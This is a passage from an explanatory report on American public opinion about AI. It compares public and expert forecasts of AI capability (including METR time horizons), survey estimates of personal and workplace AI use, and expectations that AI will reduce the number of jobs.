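Anthropic also asked how much AI involvement people would prefer in their own job for each of the 14 tasks. People were most willing to use AI on the tasks where they rated it highly. This doesn't prove that better AI would make them more willing to use it, since tasks such as customer service may score low on both questions because people value human contact. Even on research and data analysis, nearly half wanted no AI involvement in their own work. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them thought AI was as good as humans at research but still wanted none of it in their jobs, because the 75% who thought it was as good and the nearly half who wanted none add up to more than 120%.

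People are more reserved about how much of their own job AI could do. Verasight's *Many Americans in the labor force say AI could do some* (2025) reports on a July and August 2025 survey that asked 971 people how much of their job "can be done with AI", regardless of how much they use it now. The most common answer was "some" (37%), while 27% said "not much", 23% "none", 10% "most" and 3% "all". People who give these answers can still think highly of AI's research skills, because most jobs combine many tasks, some of them physical. In *What does the public think about AI?* (2025), the polling firm Public First found that men, graduates, people under 35 and existing AI users were more likely than others to think AI could do their job.

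In its Economic Index Survey, launched in April 2026, Anthropic (2026) asked regular Claude users what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own today, and what share it could do in 12 months. They chose from five bands, from "almost none" to "nearly all". Close to six in ten of about 9,700 respondents chose a higher band for next year than for today, and over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks by then.

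These people do not represent the American public. They live in many countries, and Anthropic kept only those with at least five Claude sessions within a few weeks. Women make up 12% of them. About 30% work in computing and mathematics, which account for 4% of American jobs, and another 23% are managers. The bands are also coarse, so a person who moves up one band might expect a small change or a large one, and anyone who already chose "nearly all" could not go higher.

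In Anthropic's survey, respondents with at least 15 years of experience put the share of tasks that AI could do about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year of work did. Asked which tasks AI would never be able to do, respondents most often mentioned ones that require judgment and an understanding of context, and experienced workers were especially likely to mention managing people and building trust. People in occupations where AI already does a lot expected about the same increase in what AI can do over the next year as people in occupations where it does little.

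### The latest forecasts

From April 20 to May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the most recent survey in which experts and the public were asked the same forecasting questions. The institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) and about 1,400 members of the public. Most of the public group had taken part in earlier research and been especially engaged, so they may know more about AI than the average American, although the institute weights their answers to match the population.

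One of the questions used a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its researchers first estimate how long a human expert needs for each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software. They then fit a curve to each AI model's successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b log t))

Here, t is the expert's time, a reflects the model's ability, and b reflects how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The 80% horizon is always shorter because it requires the model to be more reliable.

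The public expected much slower progress than experts and superforecasters did. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives each group's median forecast for the year a model would reach an 80% success rate on software tasks that take an expert eight hours. The medians were 2037 for the public, 2030 for the experts and 2028 for the superforecasters.

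The three groups made similar forecasts for the near future. The median forecast for the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026 was 3 hours among the public, 3.4 among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. The record when the survey began was 1.5 hours, so the public expected it to double in a little over eight months. At that pace it would reach eight hours around the end of 2027, but the public's median answer was 2037. The public's answers therefore imply that progress will slow, and the experts' answers imply a smaller slowdown. Medians from two questions need not describe the same person's views, but the public's gap of nearly ten years suggests that many people did not think through what steady doubling would lead to.

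The public has also raised its expectations less than experts and superforecasters have. In mid-2025 and spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Among those who answered both times, the average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters and from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, but only from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public.

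### Forecasts of human-level AI

The public's forecasts can be very bold when pollsters ask about AI in broader terms. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 adults by text message and through a panel in September and October 2025. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that 49% expected "expert-level" AI within two years and the same share expected "superhuman" AI within five. The institute describes the first figure as a majority, though it is slightly less than half.

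Other polls have found lower expectations. Public First found in 2025 that just over 21% of Americans expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, before the end of the decade. A superhuman system would presumably count as AGI, so at least as many people should expect AGI by about 2030 as expect superhuman AI, but the share is less than half as large. Opinion can't have moved that far within a year, so the gap must come mainly from differences in the wording, the answer options or the samples.

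A year earlier, Dupont, Ali and colleagues (2024) found in *What does the public think about AI?* that 55% of Americans thought AI would reach human-level intelligence by the end of the 2030s, compared with 56% in the previous year's poll. Respondents' forecasts had not moved earlier, even though AI had improved a great deal between the polls and 51% of respondents in 2024 said it was developing faster than they had expected.

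The Sentience Institute, a research nonprofit, has run its survey on AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) since 2021. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, summarize the results as showing that the public expects general intelligence, superintelligence and sentient AI within two to five years. In late 2024 they gave the survey to 1,099 adults recruited through Ipsos and other commercial panels, and to 1,510 recruited through Prolific. The two samples' answers differed significantly on 82% of the questions. The Ipsos sample had less experience with AI but was more likely to believe that sentient AI already existed: 29% had ever had a conversation with a robot or an AI and 17% held this belief, compared with 64% and 11% of the Prolific sample. Demographics and contact with AI did not explain most of the differences between the samples, so weighting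 on those traits would not have removed them.

Precise definitions of AGI tend to produce later forecasts. In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they did agree by then, the median expert expected it to happen in 2050.

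### Older forecasts

In 2018, the public expected human-level AI much sooner than researchers did. In that year's survey for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Zhang and Dafoe described "high-level machine intelligence" as machines that can perform almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human at each task, excluding work that law or custom reserves for people, such as jury service. Respondents' median estimates of the probability that such machines would exist were 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068.

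The median forecast of 54% for 2028 probably comes from a respondent who answered "don't know". Zhang and Dafoe assigned everyone who gave that answer the average forecast, which was 54%. For the questions about global disasters, they recorded each answer as the middle of a band of probabilities, such as 30%, 50% or 70%. The quartiles of the 2028 forecast are 30% and 70%, which suggests that they did the same here, and no band has 54% as its middle. Among the people who gave a forecast, the median would be 50% or 70%.

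Zhang and Dafoe compared the public's forecasts with those of AI researchers, whom Grace and colleagues had surveyed in 2016, by combining the answers in the same way. The public gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2026, and the researchers gave the same chance by 2061. The researchers had answered about a stricter standard, machines that beat all humans at every task, but Zhang and Dafoe doubted that this could explain the 35-year gap. Their 2017 pilot survey used another definition, AI as capable as an average human, and the public's forecasts were again much earlier than the experts'.

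Experts' forecasts have since moved closer to the public's. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the median date AI researchers gave for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 in a 2022 survey to 2047 in a 2023 survey. The paper warns that experts' answers also change substantially with how the question is framed.

In June 2023, YouGov asked 2,000 adult citizens which tasks AI would do better than professionals in ten years. Each person answered for about 15 of 30 tasks. In the poll, 55% expected AI to be better at translation, 46% at predicting the weather, and 43% each at technical support and creating software. Only 16% expected this for therapy or complex ethical decisions, and 12% for child care or elder care.

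The March poll asked 1,504 adults about occupations over only the next five years, and the shares were much lower. YouGov reports 27% for technical support, 24% for accounting, 20% for software development, 14% for customer service, 10% for journalists and 7% for doctors. The shorter period explains some of the difference between the two polls. The switch from tasks to occupations may also contribute, since a person who expects AI to make better diagnoses might still not expect it to make a better doctor.

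### Forecasts compared with events

Software gives the clearest test of the public's forecasts, and progress there has been faster than people expected. On May 8, 2026, while the Forecasting Research Institute was still collecting answers, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of 2026.

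The eight-hour forecast may be about ten years too late. METR's original chart showed task lengths doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If the 80% horizon kept that pace from 3.1 hours in May, it would reach eight hours in late October 2026, after about 5.5 months (4 × log₂(8/3.1)). With a doubling time of seven months, closer to the average since 2019, it would get there in early 2027. Both projected dates are earlier than the median forecast of any of the three groups.

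At a lower standard of reliability, AI had passed the eight-hour mark before the survey began. In January 2026, the best model that METR had measured could complete about half of the software tasks that take an expert five hours. Ajeya Cotra forecast that month that this task length would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March it was already about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative. She studies AI progress professionally and now works at METR, so people who study AI progress can underestimate it too. By late 2026, AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

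The 2018 respondents gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2026. AI does not yet meet the survey's definition, which includes physical work, but one outcome can't refute a 50% forecast. People who expected AI to master nearly all work at about the same time, however, were wrong about how evenly it would progress. The two-year forecast from the Future of Life Institute's survey runs until autumn 2027, and YouGov's forecasts run until 2028 and 2033.

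### Why such checks are hard

Most of these questions have no agreed test. YouGov's respondents had to decide for themselves whether "better" meant more accurate, cheaper, faster or more pleasant to deal with, and whether to compare AI with an average professional or an excellent one. Two people might therefore agree that an AI system reads scans more accurately than most doctors but explains the results badly, and still disagree about whether it is better.

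AI's abilities also vary widely between kinds of work. METR (2026) reports that time horizons for mathematics are similar to those for software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where a model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. A model with a five-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of three to eight minutes on those tasks. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. On a set of paid software jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between how much a job paid and how often a model succeeded at it.

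AI does worse at work that depends on judgment than at work that a computer can check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest results, published in November 2026. The new tests included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, Newsroom America reports, citing MIT Technology Review. When models had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The Claude users who thought AI lacked judgment were therefore partly right, but these results don't support a claim nearly as strong as "never".

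Even in software, the measurements have become less certain as models have improved. METR has few very long tasks, and for many of them it has had to guess how long a person would take. The 95% confidence interval around the 12-hour estimate that Cotra cites runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks which take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks which take two minutes. A model's time horizon can therefore grow from 3 to 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This matters less for the eight-hour forecast, because the relationship between task length and difficulty is much steadier for longer tasks.

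Respondents may also be judging old products, or products they have never tried. If the length of software tasks that AI can handle doubles every four months, someone who last used a chatbot six months ago remembers models that could handle tasks only about a third as long as current models can. According to Pew Research Center, a third of adults had used a chatbot as of August 2024, but more than four in five had an opinion on whether AI would be better or worse than people at customer service. So about half of all adults must have judged AI's customer service without having used a chatbot, though some may have dealt with automated phone lines.

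Experience also seems to affect views of self-driving cars. Most Americans told Public First in 2025 that they were unlikely to ride in one, mainly because they thought it was more dangerous. The gap between those unlikely and those likely to ride was much smaller where the cars were already available. Seeing the cars on the road may have made people more willing to ride, but companies may also have started in cities where residents were already more open to the technology.

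In the 2024 poll by Dupont and colleagues, respondents thought AI models were best at math and worst at sounding sympathetic, as one might expect of a computer. The researchers called this almost the opposite of the truth, because the chatbots of the time wrote warmly but often got calculations wrong. Since then, developers have greatly improved models' math through reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and reward and works best when a computer can check the answers. People who still thought in 2026 that AI was good at math were therefore correct, whether or not they had noticed the change.

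## How widely Americans use AI and expect it to spread

In the first half of 2026, between half and two thirds of American adults used AI in a given week, and between 38% and 50% of workers used it in their jobs. The figures vary because pollsters differ on what counts as AI and how recently or often people must have used it. Few pollsters ask how far Americans expect AI to spread, so there is less evidence on that.

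### Ever, weekly and daily use

The share of Americans counted as AI users can more than double depending on the period a survey asks about. *The Age of AI* (Verasight, 2025) surveyed 1,500 adults in June 2025 and found that 61% had used AI in the past month, 43% used it at least weekly and 23% used it at least daily.

The broadest survey questions about AI use don't specify a time period. YouGov (2026) found in February that 63% of Americans had used AI, though only 23% used it regularly. In the same month, Gottfried and colleagues asked whether people "ever use" a chatbot, and 49% said they did. That question leaves out people who tried a chatbot and stopped, or who use only other kinds of AI.

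Several pollsters ask whether people used AI in the past week. Ipsos gave a probability sample of 2,021 adults a list of AI services in early March for *Polling on AI usage* (2026), a series by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Half had used at least one of the services in the past week. SSRS (2026) put weekly use at 52% in February and 65% in May. Edelman reports in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* that the share of adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March to 19% in August.

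| Measure | Share of adults | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Have used AI | 63% | YouGov, February 2026 |
| Ever use a chatbot | 49% | Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 |
| Used an AI service in the past week | 50% | Epoch AI, March 2026 |
| Used an AI platform in the past week | 65% | SSRS, May 2026 |
| Use a chatbot about once a day or more | 24% | Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 |
| Used AI on six or seven days of the past week | 8%, then 19% | Edelman, March and August 2026 |

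Pew's figure for daily use in February is three times Epoch AI's for March, although the surveys were two weeks apart. Pew asked people how often they use chatbots, while Epoch AI asked on how many days they had used AI in the last week. Someone who uses a chatbot every working day but not on weekends could honestly tell Pew "about once a day". In Epoch AI's survey, the same person would have chosen "2-5 days", as 49% of weekly users did.

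Epoch AI has since changed this question. The highest answer in its October 2026 survey was "5 or more days", so people who use AI every weekday but not on weekends now belong in the top group. Any increase in that group between August and October could come from the new scale.

### What counts as AI

Far more people count as AI users when surveys ask about "interacting" with AI. In spring 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked how often people had used or interacted with AI in the past month, and classed only 195 of 1,330 respondents (15% before weighting) as non-users. At about the same time, half of the adults in Pew's survey said they did not use chatbots. Both results can be true because people also come across AI outside chatbots. Pew found that 60% of adults read the AI summaries above search results.

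AI summaries in search results also make the weekly figures harder to interpret. Among people who told Ipsos (2026) they had used Google's Gemini in the past week, 39% had typed a question into Gemini itself and 47% had seen an AI answer in ordinary Google results (respondents could choose several answers). People who only read such summaries may count themselves as AI users in one poll and as non-users in another.

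Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, also report that 65% of adults used a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in the past week. Their survey for Elon University probably doesn't independently confirm the SSRS figure, because the two samples may overlap. They interviewed 1,505 adults, including 1,163 users, from May 14 to 18, and PPC Land (2026) gives the same dates for SSRS's sample of 1,030. SSRS also ran Elon's survey the year before. If the Elon sample is SSRS's 1,030 people plus 475 extra users, then 688 of the 1,030 were users, or 67% before weighting, which is close to the reported 65%.

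The surveys disagree about when the growth happened. Rainie and Anderson compare the 65% with 52% in early 2025, whereas SSRS found 52% in February 2026. If both are right, weekly use did not change for a year and then rose 13 points in three months. But Elon's earlier figure may have measured whether people had ever used a language model. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Close encounters of the AI kind* (2025) describes the January 2025 sample as 500 adults who "have used" one, and does not mention the past week. The rise in SSRS's own series is too large to be chance, since the margin of error for a difference between two samples of about 1,000 people is roughly five points.

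Other repeated surveys also show growth in AI use. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that use increased while opinions of AI became more negative. In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share who never use AI in everyday life fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% in November. Pew's figure for chatbot use rose from 33% in August 2024 to 49% in February 2026. The true increase may be larger, because the 2024 question asked whether people had ever used a chatbot, which is easier to say yes to than the 2026 question of whether they "ever use" one.

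Use varies most with age. In Pew's 2026 survey, 66% of adults under 30 used chatbots, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over. Use was also higher among people with upper incomes (66%) than lower incomes (41%). Men and women were about equally likely to use chatbots at all, but 27% of men and 20% of women used them daily.

### Use at work

Gallup has one of the highest estimates of AI use at work. In February 2026 it surveyed 23,717 employees, and 50% used AI in their jobs, up from 21% in mid-2023, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026). The 50% appears to include people who use AI only a few times a year, since The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gives that threshold for Gallup's previous survey. Only 28% used it at least a few times a week, including 13% who used it daily.

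The economists Bick, Blandin and Deming run the longest series on generative AI at work. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that the share of workers using it for their jobs rose from 33% in August 2024 to 45% in May 2026. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* puts the share at 40.5% in August 2026. Liberty Street Economics' *Use of Gen AI in the Workplace* (2026) reports that 39% of employed people in a November 2025 New York Fed survey had used AI tools in their current job within the past 12 months.

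| Survey | Date | Share of workers | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, in Tech Newsday | February 2026 | 50% | AI, apparently at least a few times a year |
| Bick, Blandin and Deming, in Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis | May 2026 | 45% | Generative AI for the job, ages 18 to 64 |
| Bick, Blandin and Deming, in Harvard University | August 2026 | 40.5% | The same |
| New York Fed, in Liberty Street Economics | November 2025 | 39% | AI tools in the past 12 months |
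| Gottfried and colleagues | February 2026 | 38% | Chatbots for tasks at work |
| Hartley and colleagues | Late 2025 | Mid-to-high 30s | Generative AI for the job |

Gallup and Pew surveyed workers in the same month, both using probability panels, but their results differ by 12 points. Occasional users could account for the whole gap, since 22% of Gallup's workers used AI less often than a few times a week. An accountant who tried an AI feature in her company's software twice last year would count in Gallup's total, but she might well say no when Pew asks about chatbots.

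Pew's own figures also differ. Epoch AI cites an October 2025 Pew report in which roughly one in five workers used AI on the job. Work use is unlikely to have nearly doubled by February, because Gallup's total rose only from "nearly half" to 50% over about the same period. The two Pew surveys probably asked different questions.

Estimates of daily use at work also differ widely. NORC found that 23% used AI daily for professional purposes in November 2025, almost twice the 12% that Gallup reported that fall. NORC surveyed only 1,090 adults, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

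In Epoch AI's March survey of 2,021 people, 719 had a job and had used AI in the past week, and 51% of those had used it at least as much for work as for personal purposes. If 59% of the whole sample had jobs, as in Pew's survey, a rough estimate is that 31% of workers used AI this way in the past week (0.51 × 719 / (0.59 × 2,021)). That is close to Gallup's 28% for use at least a few times a week.

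### Two series with the same question

Hartley and colleagues copied several questions word for word from Bick, Blandin and Deming, including their main one on the use of generative AI. Differences between the two series should therefore come mostly from the samples. Hartley and colleagues recruited workers through the survey company Dynata and included those over 65, whereas Bick and his co-authors use Qualtrics and stop at age 64.

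The two series show similar levels of adoption but different trends. Hartley and colleagues found that adoption reached about 30% by the end of March 2025, then rose to the mid-to-high 30s and stopped growing. They point out that Google searches for "ChatGPT" and "Gemini" had also declined. That is weak support for a plateau, because regular users have little need to search for a chatbot by name. The other series reached 45% the following May, so any plateau was probably temporary.

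The later drop to 40.5% is harder to explain. Bick, Blandin and Deming survey about 3,500 workers in each wave, so chance would account for a change of only about three points, even with a design effect of two. The mix of people who answer may have changed, or the season may matter, since most teachers are not teaching in August. Comparing August 2024 with August 2026 avoids any seasonal effect and gives an increase of 7.5 points.

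These percentages count people, not how much they use AI. The Harvard tracker found that workers spent 5.3% of their working hours using generative AI in August 2026. If users and non-users work equally long hours, users spend about 13% of their working time on it (5.3/40.5), or roughly five hours of a 40-hour week. Hartley and colleagues also found that the median user spent five hours a week on it.

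### Who uses AI at work

College graduates and higher earners are much more likely to use AI at work. In the New York Fed's survey, 58.7% of college graduates had used it at work in the past year, compared with 22.9% of other workers. The share was 15.9% among people earning under $50,000 and 66.3% among those earning over $200,000.

Many people use AI at work without their employer providing it. In Epoch AI's survey, half of those who used AI for work relied on a personal subscription or a free service, while a third used one their employer provided. In the New York Fed's survey, 37% of workers said their workplace did not offer AI tools, and 11% said their employer prohibited them. AI has also begun to change some people's jobs. Among employed people who had used AI in the past week, 20% said it now did parts of their job they used to do themselves, and 15% had taken on new tasks because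 of it.

Bick, Blandin and Deming used their survey to compare AI use across occupations. They showed nearly 14,000 workers the ten tasks that a government-sponsored database lists as most important in their occupation, and asked which ones they did and which ones AI regularly helped with. More than 80% of occupations had at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but only 40% had at least half. Adoption ranged from 87.3% among computer and information research scientists to 5.3% among animal caretakers.

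The share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do, called its occupational exposure, explained roughly half of the variation in adoption between occupations on some measures. But adoption in some occupations differed greatly from the predictions. The predicted rate for medical secretaries was 61%, while 16.8% actually used AI, perhaps because they handle private records. Nearly half of laundry and dry-cleaning workers used AI, about double the predicted share.

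### How far people expect AI to spread

Rainie and Anderson asked directly about AI's future influence, which few surveys do. In their survey, 18% of Americans said AI already heavily influenced their daily routine, 45% expected it to do so within five years, and 16% expected that it would never affect them significantly. These are shares of all adults, but many of their other results cover only AI users. For example, 20% of users, or about 13% of adults, had built a custom AI agent.

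Many of those who expect AI to heavily influence their routine by 2031 already use it. Since 65% of adults used a language model weekly but only 18% reported a heavy influence, at least 47% were weekly users who did not yet feel one. At most 37% of adults gave an answer other than "already" or "within five years", so at least 10% were weekly users who expected a heavy influence by 2031.

Most adults who don't use chatbots think they're unlikely to start in the next 12 months. When Pew asked them, 5% said they were extremely or very likely to use one in that time, 16% somewhat likely, 27% not too likely and 40% not at all likely. The other 12% were unsure. If everyone who was at least somewhat likely started and nobody stopped, the share of adults who use chatbots would rise from 49% to about 60% by February 2027. If only those who were extremely or very likely started, it would rise to 52%.

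More people may start using chatbots than those intentions suggest. Pew's figure rose by 16 points in the 18 months before the survey, and growth would continue at that pace only if nearly everyone who was "somewhat likely" to start did so. Six in ten non-users said a lack of interest was a major reason for not using chatbots, while 29% cited not knowing how. Training alone would therefore not persuade most of them, but they might become more interested if an employer or a familiar app introduced them to AI.

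In the New York Fed's survey, about 60% of workers did not consider AI training important. Of those, 48.5%, or about 29% of all workers, said this was because they did not expect to use AI in their job. Among the 38% who did consider training important, 39.2%, or about 15% of all workers, said one reason was that there won't be many jobs without AI. Both shares of all workers are minimums, because the survey gave each list of reasons to only some of them.

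Some of the workers who expect to avoid AI may be wrong, as the case of the laundry workers suggests. Bick, Blandin and Deming also found that people who had used generative AI for at least six months used it for more of their work tasks. They conclude that workers will probably use it more as they gain experience, even in occupations where many have already tried it.

### What people would accept

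People can expect AI to spread into work they would rather leave to humans, and can accept its use in jobs where they don't expect it. *Performance or Principle* (Friis and Riley, 2025), by two Harvard Business School researchers, measured acceptance using 23,570 ratings of 940 occupations from Americans sampled with quotas to match the census. The study had 2,357 respondents, according to Poznań University of Economics and Business' *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, so each person rated ten occupations on average, and each occupation received about 25 ratings.

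Friis and Riley wanted to separate objections to AI's poor performance, which should fade as it improves, from objections on principle, which hold however capable AI becomes. Overall, respondents accepted automation in about 30% of occupations with today's AI. The share rose to 58% when they imagined AI that was more capable and cheaper than a human.

*Americans Support AI Taking 30% Of Jobs, According to New Study* (Allwork.Space, 2026) reports strong resistance to automating jobs that involve trust, care and human meaning. Few Americans expect AI to outdo professionals at work such as child care, so some respondents may have rejected automation because they could not imagine AI doing such work well, even when asked to assume it could.

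Each occupation received only about 25 ratings, so the result for any single occupation is imprecise. If half the raters accepted automation, the margin of error would be about 20 points, even in a random sample. The percentages also refer to occupations rather than jobs, although the Allwork.Space headline equates the two. Some occupations employ millions of people and others a few thousand, so 30% of occupations could contain far more or far less than 30% of workers.

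The rise to 58% is not a forecast. Respondents assumed that AI would be better and cheaper than people, so their answers don't show whether or when they expect this to happen. Employers may also automate jobs that the public wants people to do, or keep people in jobs that the public would let machines do.

Public acceptance can influence what employers do. In SUFE's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs*, Riley warns that businesses may put off customers and employees by automating certain tasks, even if AI does them better. This risk should matter most where customers can easily go elsewhere. But acceptance alone does not lead to use. Between 94% and 96% of respondents in the Harvard study approved of AI as a tool to support human work, but only about half of American workers use it at work.

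## Whether Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs

In June 2026, 71% of American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in August 2024, according to Pew Research Center (2026). The share expecting more jobs was 5% in both surveys. The share expecting little difference fell from 14% to 10%, and the share who were not sure fell from 16% to 14%.

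The rise of seven points is too large to be chance. The margin of error for the 3,488 adults in the 2026 survey was ±1.8 points, and for the change between two surveys of that size it would be about ±2.5 points. The balance between pessimists and optimists hardly changed, though. In both years, 93% of the people who expected a change in either direction expected fewer jobs (64/69 and 71/76). The increase in pessimists came mainly from people who had expected little difference or had no opinion.

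Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that general concern about AI, unlike the expectation of fewer jobs, barely changed, with 51% of adults more concerned than excited in 2024 and 52% in 2026. Adults under 30, however, became more pessimistic on both questions. The share more concerned than excited rose from 39% to 55%, and the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73%, about the same as among people aged 30 to 49 (74%) and 50 to 64 (72%). Adults aged 65 and over are the least likely to expect fewer jobs, at 63%, up from 58%.

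### Other national polls

Quinnipiac found a faster rise. In its phone polls, the share of adults who thought advances in AI would reduce the number of job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, while the share expecting an increase fell from 13% to 7% (Quinnipiac University, 2026). The second poll had a margin of error of ±3.3 points (Bloomberg, *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them*, 2026), so chance can't explain the 14-point rise. Quinnipiac asked about "job opportunities" without setting a date, so a person who expects a few bad years for hiring could answer "decrease" and still tell Pew that AI will make little difference over 20 years.

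In Verasight's May 2026 survey, 68% agreed that AI would cause "widespread job losses" within ten years, including 26% who agreed strongly. Only 1% strongly disagreed. Someone could agree with this statement and still expect the total number of jobs to stay the same, if they thought AI would create as many jobs as it destroyed.

Most Americans already expected AI to reduce the number of jobs before ChatGPT was released. In September and October 2017, Gallup and Northeastern University surveyed 3,297 adults by mail at randomly sampled addresses, and 73% said AI would eliminate more jobs than it created. Blue-collar workers (82%) were more likely to say so than white-collar workers (71%). The three published answers add up to 100%, so there was apparently no "not sure" option. Leaving the unsure out of Pew's figures gives 77% for 2024 (64/83) and 83% for 2026 (71/86), so expectations have probably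 worsened since 2017.

| Survey | Fewer jobs | Little or no difference | More jobs | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, autumn 2017 | 73% | 13% | 14% | Not reported |
| Pew Research Center, August 2024 | 64% | 14% | 5% | 16% |
| Quinnipiac University, April 2025 | 56% | 24% | 13% | 7% |
| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | 70% | 18% | 7% | 5% |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 71% | 10% | 5% | 14% |

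In 2017, many people who expected job losses still welcomed AI. In the Gallup survey, 76% thought AI would fundamentally change how people work and live, and 77% of those (59% of all adults) thought the changes would be mostly or very positive. Since 73% of adults expected a net loss of jobs, at least three in ten must have expected both job losses and positive changes.

### What AI experts expected

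Between August and October 2024, Pew Research Center also put its 20-year question to the AI experts it had found through conferences. They were less pessimistic than the public, with 39% expecting fewer jobs, 19% expecting more and about a third expecting little difference. The fair comparison is with the public's 2024 figure of 64%, since the experts may also have changed their minds by 2026. People who publish research on AI do not necessarily know much about labor markets.

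The two groups agreed more about particular occupations. In both, 73% expected fewer cashiers, and about 60% expected fewer journalists. Experts were more pessimistic than the public about truck drivers (62% against 33%) and lawyers (38% against 23%), while the public was more pessimistic about teachers (43% against 31%) and doctors. Experts expected cuts in many of the same occupations as the public, but fewer of them thought the total number of jobs would fall, possibly because they had more faith that new kinds of work would appear. One expert, however, told Pew that AI might create ten jobs for every 1,000 it took away.

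Experts also disagreed a decade earlier. In 2014, Pew Research Center asked a group of them whether AI and robots would displace more jobs than they created by 2025, and 48% said yes while 52% said no. The United States had more jobs in 2025 than in 2014, which supports the majority's forecast, although total employment doesn't show how many jobs the technology destroyed or created. Nobody can check Pew's newer forecasts this way until the 2040s.

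### Other countries

Americans are more pessimistic about AI and jobs than people in most other countries. Pew asked its 20-year question in 37 countries for a report published in September 2026, and overall more people expected job losses than job growth (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). According to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026), the median share expecting fewer jobs was 46%, and only South Korea and Australia, both at 76%, exceeded the American 71%; in Nigeria, slightly more people expected more jobs (27%) than fewer (26%).

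People elsewhere are often unsure, which accounts for some of the difference. The median share who were not sure was 25%, compared with 14% in the United States. Leaving those people out raises the American share expecting fewer jobs to 83% and the international one to roughly 68%, so a gap of about 15 points remains. (The second figure is rough because the medians for different answers can come from different countries.)

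By contrast, in an older Pew survey, from 2018, 65% of Americans thought automation would definitely or probably cause significant job losses, the lowest share among ten countries, Taipei Times (2018) reported. The two rankings cover different countries and the 2018 question was about automation, so they don't prove that Americans have become more pessimistic relative to people in other countries.

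### Faster growth without more jobs

Americans are more hopeful about AI's effect on economic growth than about its effect on jobs. In October 2026, the polling firm CivicScience surveyed more than 7,300 adults online about AI for the news site Axios. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the results as net scores, the percentage of positive responses minus the percentage of negative ones. Faster economic growth scored +10, the only positive score among six topics, and creating more jobs scored −30.4.

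These expectations are compatible. An economy's output equals the number of workers multiplied by the average output of each, so for small changes

growth in output ≈ growth in employment + growth in output per worker.

Suppose that without AI, employment would grow by 0.5% a year and output per worker by 1.5%, so the economy would grow by about 2%. If AI raised growth in output per worker to 4% a year but made employment shrink by 1% a year, the economy would grow by about 3%. After ten years, it would be about a third larger than at the start and have about 10% fewer jobs.

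Whether the economy would grow without adding jobs depends largely on what happens to the extra income. If AI makes some goods cheaper, people can spend the savings on other things, and companies may hire workers to provide them. That would offset the job losses, unless AI could also do most of the new work.

The net scores don't show how many people expect both a growing economy and falling employment, and some who do may not have considered that this requires output per worker to rise. Yet Pew Research Center found that in 2024 only 17% of the public thought it extremely or very likely that AI would make people more productive, compared with 74% of experts. Some of the other 83% may have expected AI to replace workers rather than help them, which would also raise output per remaining worker.

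Berkowitz interprets the result as a gap between AI's collective effects and its effects on individuals. But the number of jobs in the country is also a collective outcome, and a respondent can expect it to fall without expecting personal harm.

### The country's jobs and one's own

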